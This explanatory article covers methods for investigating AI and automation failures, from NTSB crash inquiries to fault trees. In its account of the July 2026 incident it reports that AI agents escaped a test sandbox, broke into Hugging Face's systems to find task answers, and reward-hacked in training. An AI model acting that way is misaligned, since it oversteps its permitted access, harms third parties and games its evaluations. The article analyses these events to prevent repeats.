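# Investigating AI failures after the fact: methods, evidence and limits

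## What does an investigation of an AI failure try to establish?

After an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, an investigation tries to establish what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat. People have long investigated failures in aircraft, factories and hospitals this way. AI is harder to investigate in one respect, because much of a modern AI system is a learned component. Engineers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules, so nobody can find the reason for a bad decision by reading the source code. Investigators therefore combine methods from older fields, such as crash inquiries and computer forensics, with experiments on the model itself.

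People disagree about which events deserve an investigation. In the broad sense, an incident is any event in which an AI system caused harm or could easily have done so. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ mainly over whether to include events that could easily have caused harm but didn't. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them. The European Union's AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, though it also covers some deception by a model before any harm occurs. Industries with a longer record of accidents routinely collect reports of near misses, because a near miss can expose a hazard without anyone dying.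 Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting such reports in AI.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, working through many steps on their own with tools such as a command line. OpenAI had placed them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July through a flaw in supporting software. They were looking for solutions to the test tasks, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might store them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.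 Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). It made the break-in public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI staff had let earlier warnings pass, but began investigating after a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July they connected the activity with the break-in and informed Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

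Even the starting date of the Hugging Face incident differs between accounts. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report of 24 July, cited two unnamed people who put the first attempt to leave the sandbox at around 9 July. Hugging Face also dates the start of the attack to 9 July, according to the chronology in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) reported his finding, along with OpenAI's reply that it had already disclosed the May event. The researchers who reviewed the evidence stressed that nothing in it pointed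 to a breach in May.

Sidhu and colleagues list the question of when an incident begins and ends among the field's open problems. In this case, an investigator who dates the start to May instead of July can't treat the events of May as background, and has to explain why nobody stopped the agents for two months.

### The stages of the work

The best-known procedure comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets it out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil flight. ICAO's definition, quoted in *Safety Occurrence Investigation*, gives an investigation one purpose, to prevent accidents. Under that definition, investigators gather information, analyse it, draw conclusions about causes and, where appropriate, recommend safety measures. They publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within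 about twelve months, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The final report presents the facts, then the analysis, then the conclusions, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots. Because the facts are separate from the analysis, a reader who rejects the analysis can still use them.

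Investigators need to secure the evidence first, because logs expire, memories fade and urgent work to stop the damage can destroy traces. Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines that the agents had compromised, and a rebuilt machine no longer holds what an intruder left on it. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an outside account that the agents had been using for storage, and they found login credentials for Hugging Face in those files. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The two companies concluded from this match that they were probably looking at the same event. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need organisational records as well as technical ones, to show who changed a design, who approved it and which risks the company had decided to accept.

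Investigators use the evidence to build a timeline. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to put in order, and used a language model to do in hours what it says would usually take days. Even then, the company could not tell from its own logs which model had driven the agents. It supposed that an attacker had used either an unrestricted open model or a commercial one tricked into ignoring its safety rules. Only OpenAI's records could show that the agents had been taking a test.

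After establishing a timeline, investigators try to determine which events affected the outcome. Their recommendations should follow from that analysis. Hugging Face fixed the weak points in its data processing and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes. OpenAI drew up a longer plan covering containment, monitoring, model training and incident response.

The last step is follow-up, in which someone checks that the changes were made and that they work. This step is easy to skip because the public has usually lost interest by then. For example, OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Follow-up would mean testing that claim against new cases, including ones the monitor's designers had not seen.

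### How an investigation differs from an audit, an enforcement action and a lawsuit

Other inquiries may examine the same events for different purposes. An auditor checks whether a system or company meets a stated standard, and can do so without an accident having occurred. An enforcement agency determines whether someone broke the law and what penalty fits. A court hearing a lawsuit decides whether the defendant owes the claimant a remedy. An investigator tries to find out what would prevent a repeat, and for that purpose a lawful decision can matter more than an unlawful one. Under ICAO's definitions, which IFALPA's *Removal of causes in final reports* reproduces, identifying a cause does not mean assigning fault or liability.

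In practice the inquiries overlap. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it told the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got out of control.

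A technical finding about how OpenAI trained its models would not answer Schneier's question, because a prosecutor would have to show what people at the company knew or intended. Engineers also could not learn from a conviction which part of the training to change.

### Causes, factors and the counterfactual test

The vocabulary of causes is easiest to learn from an example simpler than a computer failure. Suppose a family goes away for the weekend, and on Saturday the fifteen-year-old rubber hose behind their washing machine splits. The supply tap is open, so water runs until they return on Sunday night. Because lint has clogged the floor drain, the water comes through the neighbour's ceiling.

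To find out which of these facts mattered, an investigator can use the counterfactual test, which means asking of each fact what would have happened if only that fact had been different. If the tap had been shut, there would have been no flood. If the drain had been clear, the kitchen floor would still have got wet, but the neighbour's ceiling would have stayed dry. The colour of the washing machine would have made no difference.

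A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. The clogged drain is one, because it could not have flooded the kitchen without water from somewhere else. ICAO uses the counterfactual test in its definition of a contributing factor as something that, "if eliminated, avoided or absent", would have made the event less probable or its consequences less severe.

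A root cause is the underlying factor whose removal is said to prevent the incident from recurring. People can reasonably disagree about which factor that is. A plumber would name the old hose, while the building's manager might name the lack of a schedule for replacing hoses, since a schedule would protect every kitchen instead of just one. Both answers pass the counterfactual test, which can show whether a factor made a difference but not how far back to look.

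### What a learned component changes

When a payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can usually find the line that does the wrong sum and correct it. The vendor could likewise repair part of the July 2026 failure, because the agents got out through flaws in ordinary code. But the agents' tendency to look for answers on another company's servers was not written in any line of code. It lay in the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, which engineers cannot read as they would read a program.

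Repairing the code does little to change the behaviour a model has learned. On 5 and 6 July, before the break-in, OpenAI blocked the flaws that agents had used to compromise the same supporting software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

Outputs also vary between runs. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, and small differences grow over hundreds of steps, so two agents with the same task may do quite different things. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an outside inquiry, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved in the July events. At least one refused to take part, and its reasoning, quoted on the discussion forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*,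 described another agent's uploads as malicious. Because a single rerun establishes very little, the counterfactual test for a learned component has to compare rates. Investigators run the model many times with the suspected factor and many times without it, and count how often the behaviour appears in each case.

By the time an investigation begins, the model may have been changed or retired. Developers routinely do both, and they have good reason to act fast after an incident. The model that did most of the work in July was an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026), in an update of 28 July to its first disclosure, wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". This was a sensible way to contain the model, and encrypting the weights preserves them. But anyone who wants to repeat the agents' runs needs the company's permission and has to recreate the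 conditions in which the agents worked.

The most troublesome difference is that the same behaviour can come from the data, the rewards used in training, the instructions or the circumstances of the moment. OpenAI found signs of several of these causes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research prototype, it saw that such out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. Data is also a possible cause, since the company plans to filter artificially generated training data more strictly for material that could introduce or reinforce bad behaviour.

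Circumstances also mattered. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised to coordinate. Agents seem to have gone beyond what they were permitted to do when they were stuck. But agents allowed more reasoning also used the board more, and hard tasks tend to take more reasoning, so it is unclear from the 93 per cent alone whether agents used the board because the tasks were hard or because they spent longer on them.

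The evidence about instructions comes closer to a proper test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced the lighter setup that it uses for research with the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any task) and surrounding software of Codex, its commercial coding product. With this change, its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than one per cent of its earlier level. Because the prompt and the software changed together, the experiments do not show which of them caused the drop. They also do not rule out the training rewards as a cause of the attacks, since a good instruction may suppress a habit that training produced.

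OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants investigators to look for earlier causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed that companies log such episodes systematically and examine the gravest for the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. The remedy depends on the cause. OpenAI can fix the test if the impossible tasks were mainly to blame. But if the models learned from their rewards to get around obstacles, they will keep doing so in other tasks, and fixing the test will only make the habit harder to notice.

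## How have safety boards investigated crashes of automated vehicles?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency outside the car industry, investigates some crashes of automated vehicles and publishes its findings. It has investigated air, rail, sea and road accidents since 1967. Between May 2016 and March 2019 it investigated four crashes of partly automated cars, three of them fatal, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). These cases show how much investigators can find out about a learned component when they have access to the logs, the wreck and the company's engineers.

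### How the NTSB works

Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticise regulators whose rules may have contributed to an accident. For cars, the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which, unlike the NTSB, can set vehicle standards and order recalls.

The NTSB can demand documents and testimony by subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. It gets much of its evidence more easily, through what it calls the party system. The board invites companies and public bodies to join the investigation as parties if their products, staff or work were involved and they can supply technical knowledge. Their engineers then gather facts in groups led by NTSB staff. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent the victims' claims cannot take part. The parties may propose conclusions, but the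 board's staff write the analysis.

The arrangement has an obvious weakness, since a manufacturer with a lot to lose helps establish the facts. But its engineers are often the only people who can decode the car's data. As a partial safeguard, the board places the factual reports in a public docket, where outsiders can check them. One example is the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page account by the specialist group that studied the self-driving software in the 2018 Uber crash.

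At the end of an investigation, the board's members adopt a report that states the probable cause (the board's formal causal finding) and usually some contributing factors. The report doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law keeps it out of civil suits for damages. It also makes nonbinding recommendations. When the NTSB (2019) sent NHTSA its recommendations from the Uber case, it wrote that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days".

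### The seconds before the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car by adding its own sensors and software to a Volvo. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact.

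The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
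| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

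The software never classified her as a pedestrian. That error alone need not have been fatal, because the car had tracked an object at her position all along. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it repeatedly lost the record of her steady walk across the road. When a classification lasted for a moment, the software predicted her path from how that type of object usually moves. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car, when she was walking into its path.

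At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. No alarm sounded during that second.

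Even after the second had passed, the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. Uber's limits on braking made this unlikely. They capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. Starting from no braking, a car under those limits needs 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the software detected the emergency. A collision was now unavoidable under the software's rules, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

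The Volvo came from the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

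### The operator and the company

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. The NTSB measured her gaze from a camera inside the car and found that she had looked down there for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no such use. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

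Investigators then asked what an attentive driver could have done. They visited the site at night, checked the sight lines and used police measurements of how well the car could brake on that road. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

The board also found that Uber's self-driving division, which employed more than 1,000 people, had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had those duties but no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver then also had to record events on a laptop, which the second person had done before.

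Uber could have checked on its operators through the cameras, but managers usually looked at the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones. Uber's policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Vasquez had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

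The board gave as the probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- ineffective oversight of operators
- a lack of measures against operators' growing complacency about the automation.

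It traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation manages safety. It also cited two factors outside the company. Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department had not adequately supervised automated vehicle testing.

### What the board could explain without opening the network

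Investigators could work out most of this explanation without looking inside a neural network. The software recorded its classifications, predictions and plans, so they could follow an error from one stage to the next. Engineers had written the rules that discarded Herzberg's past positions and delayed the braking, so people could read and criticise those rules, and Uber changed them after the crash. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe.

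The board explains the classification in much less detail. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. But in another passage, it writes that the system could classify people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians, and could sometimes predict from their speed that they would cross. So the missing rule about jaywalking helps to explain why the system predicted her path wrongly, but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. To explain that, investigators would have needed to run the counterfactual test on the model, for example by changing her clothes, the bicycle or the lighting in simulation.

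Uber ran one simulation of the crash, using software from September 2018. This version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked early enough to prevent the crash. The result suggests that the later software would have avoided the real crash, but it does not show which change was responsible. In the six months between the two versions, Uber had changed how the software combined data from its sensors and how it predicted paths.

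The gap mattered little for the board's purposes, because the board assumed that an experimental system would misclassify things and asked why no other safeguard caught the error. That approach works well when ordinary software, a second braking system and a person are there to catch a learned component's mistakes. It would be harder to apply to a car in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because investigators might have no recorded label like "bicycle" to follow.

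### The Mountain View crash and Tesla's removal

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on a highway in Mountain View, California, steered into the paved wedge between the main road and an exit ramp and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the 38-year-old driver. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system for keeping a car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic. He still had to watch the road at all times.

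The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the probable cause as Tesla's Autopilot steering the car out of its lane "due to system limitations" and the driver failing to respond, because he was relying too much on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The board named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as a contributing factor. It also found that his injuries were worse because an earlier collision had wrecked the shock absorber in front of the barrier he hit.

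The two findings are hard to reconcile. In both crashes the software made a serious error and a distracted person failed to correct it. The death would have been prevented if either the software or the person had acted correctly, so both pass the counterfactual test. One possible reason for the difference is that Autopilot actively steered towards the barrier, while Uber's software failed to avoid someone. Another is that Uber employed Vasquez specifically to catch the errors of an unfinished system. Neither reason shows that the software mattered less in Tempe, and the board could have worded its finding so that Uber's software appeared in the first sentence.

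The Mountain View case also led to a dispute over Tesla's role as a party. During the investigation, Tesla announced that the driver had received warnings earlier in the trip and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had withdrawn voluntarily. A company that is no longer a party cannot take part in the fact-finding, but it can still be subpoenaed. Tesla still worked with the NTSB after the dispute. Following a fatal Autopilot crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, it gave investigators still images from all eight of the car's cameras, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

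Across such cases, the board has come to treat drivers' inattention as a design problem. Many cars monitor attention by detecting whether the driver touches the steering wheel, a method that the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls inadequate. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a human-factors paper on the Mountain View findings, likewise urges minimum legal requirements for how such cars communicate with drivers. The problem extends beyond Tesla. After a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024, the board examined alcohol-impaired driving, the limits of driver monitoring and deficiencies in how Ford had implemented its partial automation, according to the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*.

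### The board's investigations in 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. The board's preliminary page, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had switched it on, but says he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. It also says the car was going faster than 70 miles per hour in a 30 zone when it crashed.

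Some news outlets treated this finding as settling the cause of the crash. According to the summary at the top of The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the NTSB concluded that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said more cautiously that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. The board had not determined a probable cause and said that all aspects remained under investigation.

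A fully pressed accelerator pedal doesn't show why the driver pressed it. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that the driver said he had passed out after switching on the system while changing the music. If that is true, investigators would want to know whether the car detected that he was unresponsive. They might also ask whether a driver-assistance system should allow such acceleration towards the end of a residential street. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, the board said it would examine both the driver's engagement and the system's performance, and expected to publish a final report in 12 to 24 months.

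Tesla's head of AI had published the same account of the accelerator on 22 June, more than three weeks before the board did. The board's July page nevertheless lists Tesla as a party to the investigation, though the company may have published its account before becoming a party.

The board has also been investigating Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, since January 2026. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued after Waymo updated its software and issued a recall in December 2025. Waymo told CBS News that none of the events had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school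 buses*).

In one of these events, on 12 January, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, according to preliminary findings. Its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

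The answer was wrong, but human error does not fully explain what happened. The car had needed help to recognise flashing lights and extended stop arms in clear weather, and Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could lead the car to drive on. The wrong answer also explains only this event. To explain the whole series, the board would have to establish how often the cars requested help and how often they drove on without requesting it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Regulators use such a query to check whether an earlier recall solved the problem.

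In a second Waymo case, on 23 January, a car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo stated that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that according to its peer-reviewed model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. This comparison appears to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed as the car. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going slower, and Blad notes that NHTSA is looking at how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

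### Do these investigations blame the human too readily?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this worry after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator who had limited control over an automated system can similarly end up absorbing the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused much more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

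Vasquez's position resembled the one Elish describes. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An operator following that instruction has to wait to see whether the car will react, and in Tempe the car gave no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Research on automation complacency strengthens the objection. Automation complacency is a decline in performance that occurs when people monitor an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch for failures of an automated system while doing two other tasks. The participants missed more failures when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task. The NTSB cites this experiment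 along with evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and concludes that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. When Uber removed the second crew member, it relied even more on the remaining operator's ability to monitor the automation.

The board calls Vasquez's behaviour deliberate and also describes it as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency usually means that attention drifts, but her programme was already streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Both descriptions can be partly true, since dozens of uneventful trips may have convinced her that watching a programme was safe, but she still chose to do it. The extra work of recording events doesn't explain her behaviour, because she had not touched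 the tablet for 19 minutes.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from prosecutors in the county where the crash happened, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. This outcome looks very much like a moral crumple zone. The board's finding cannot have caused the decision not to charge Uber, though, because the board adopted its report eight months later. In Katy, too, according to the local news site Covering Katy, prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the board published anything about the accelerator.

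The best defense of the prosecution is that operators have real duties. Uber had trained Vasquez for three weeks, partly to watch for jaywalkers, and had forbidden her to use a phone. Arizona law also bans drivers from watching video. Her control was limited because she couldn't know what the software had concluded, but she had a brake and a clear view, and the board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them. Elish's argument is more persuasive when operators do their best with a machine they cannot understand than when they aren't watching the road.

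The board's report as a whole does not excuse Uber. Eleven of its nineteen findings concern the company's software or management, and its six recommendations go to Uber, regulators and an association of state motor vehicle officials. The problem is the statement of probable cause, which most people will read first and many will read alone. The board may also be inclined to look for human error from the start. When the NTSB testified to the Senate after the Tempe investigation, it linked the large majority of American road deaths directly to such errors.

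Replacing Vasquez would not have been enough to prevent another crash. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using their phones, though there is no way to know how common the habit was, because managers mostly checked people whom someone had reported. After the crash, Uber brought back the second crew member and installed a camera that chimes and sends a supervisor a report when the driver looks away for several seconds. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first loop that night, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. With the new camera, a supervisor could have known about this before she returned to that stretch.

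## What can fault trees, five whys and barrier analysis show when a component was learned?

The Tempe crash required two simultaneous failures, one by the software and one by its operator. Engineers often analyse such combinations with a diagram called a fault tree. Rausand (2005) traces the method to 1962, when Bell Laboratories used it to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Fault trees can also be used to estimate probabilities. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early risk calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

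### How a fault tree works

The analyst writes the accident at the top of the page, as the top event, and works downwards by asking what could have caused it. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an AND gate if they all have to occur together. Each branch ends in a basic event, which the analyst does not break down any further.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. An underwater camera streams video from in front of the lock. People watching online can ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish, or the lock operator can spot it on the video. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

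A cut set is any group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. The lock's two minimal cut sets are the electricity failure on its own, and the public's failure together with the operator's. Even without numbers, the city can see from this list that one power cut can make the whole arrangement fail.

To calculate a probability, the analyst needs two rules. For an OR gate with two causes, the analyst adds their probabilities and subtracts the chance that both occur, which is tiny when the causes are rare. For an AND gate, the rule is

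P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened).

If A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely, the analyst can simply multiply their separate probabilities.

Suppose a car's perception software fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and its operator is inattentive in 1 of 100. If these events are independent, they coincide in 1 of 100,000 encounters. But people tend to watch automation less closely when it rarely fails. If reliable software makes the operator inattentive in 1 of 5 encounters, the two coincide in 1 of 5,000, twenty times as often. The fault tree looks the same in both cases. Making the software fail a tenth as often would lower the rate only to 1 in 50,000, still twice the original estimate, and might make the operator even less attentive.

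### Using the tree after an accident

Safety engineers mostly use fault trees to find out what could go wrong, whereas an investigator wants to know which events caused a failure that has already happened. The simple counterfactual test can fail to identify them. Suppose the electricity in Utrecht fails on a day when the public and the operator have both missed the fish. The lock would have stayed shut even with electricity, because nobody had raised the alert, and even with an alert, because there was no power to open it. No single event passes the test, although the lock failed for a reason.

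Caltais and colleagues address this with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definitions of what it means for one event to have caused another. Under two of the three main definitions, every event in a minimal cut set counts as a cause if the whole set occurred, so all three failures at the lock would count. This matters for AI systems with several safeguards, because a company could otherwise excuse each broken safeguard by pointing out that another was broken too.

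### What the failure rate of a learned component means

Pumps wear out, so engineers can estimate their failure rate by counting how many fail in a thousand hours of use. Ordinary software does not wear out, so aviation guidelines avoid failure probabilities for it and rely on a rigorous development process instead, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Pai departs from this practice by putting a neural network into a fault tree. The network detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew.

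Pai calls the network's basic event insufficient performance, because the network can miss a sign without anything having broken. A trained network of this kind always gives the same answer to the same image, so if it misses a sign in one particular image, it will miss it in that image every time. Chance comes in only through the images that the camera happens to supply. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as

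P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong,

where P(x) is how often the input x occurs. It follows that the network has no failure rate of its own. If an airline moves the aircraft to a foggier airport, the rate may rise even though nobody has changed the network.

The rate is also hard to measure. Pai calculates that developers would need at least 26,393 independent, representative images to estimate an error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence. After an accident, an investigator usually wants the rate for much narrower conditions, such as a wet runway at dusk, and the test set may contain only a few images of those conditions.

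In Pai's system, the network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety target is to miss a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, Pai's formula gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000, which meets the target. But the 12 images show the same sign through the same camera within a few seconds, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, the system misses one sign in ten at the same 10 per cent error rate.

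Pai accepts that the images are not independent. The calculation is meant only to set requirements, and developers must then test the system on realistic sequences. That is reasonable for design, but an investigator may find that a network met its requirement for single images and was still likely to miss the sign that mattered.

Errors in which nothing has broken are also hard to notice, because a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) lists possible causes of a wrong prediction and scores each for how often it occurs, how serious it is and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for a hardware failure, 30 for an improper input and 240 for a model that is not robust. These are ratings, not measured rates, but much of the gap comes from detection, where a hardware failure, which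 people soon notice, scores 1 and a model that is not robust scores 10.

### Five whys

Five whys is a much quicker method. A team writes down the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why about each answer in turn, for about five rounds. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends it only for simple problems and advises against relying on it for incidents that arise from complex systems.

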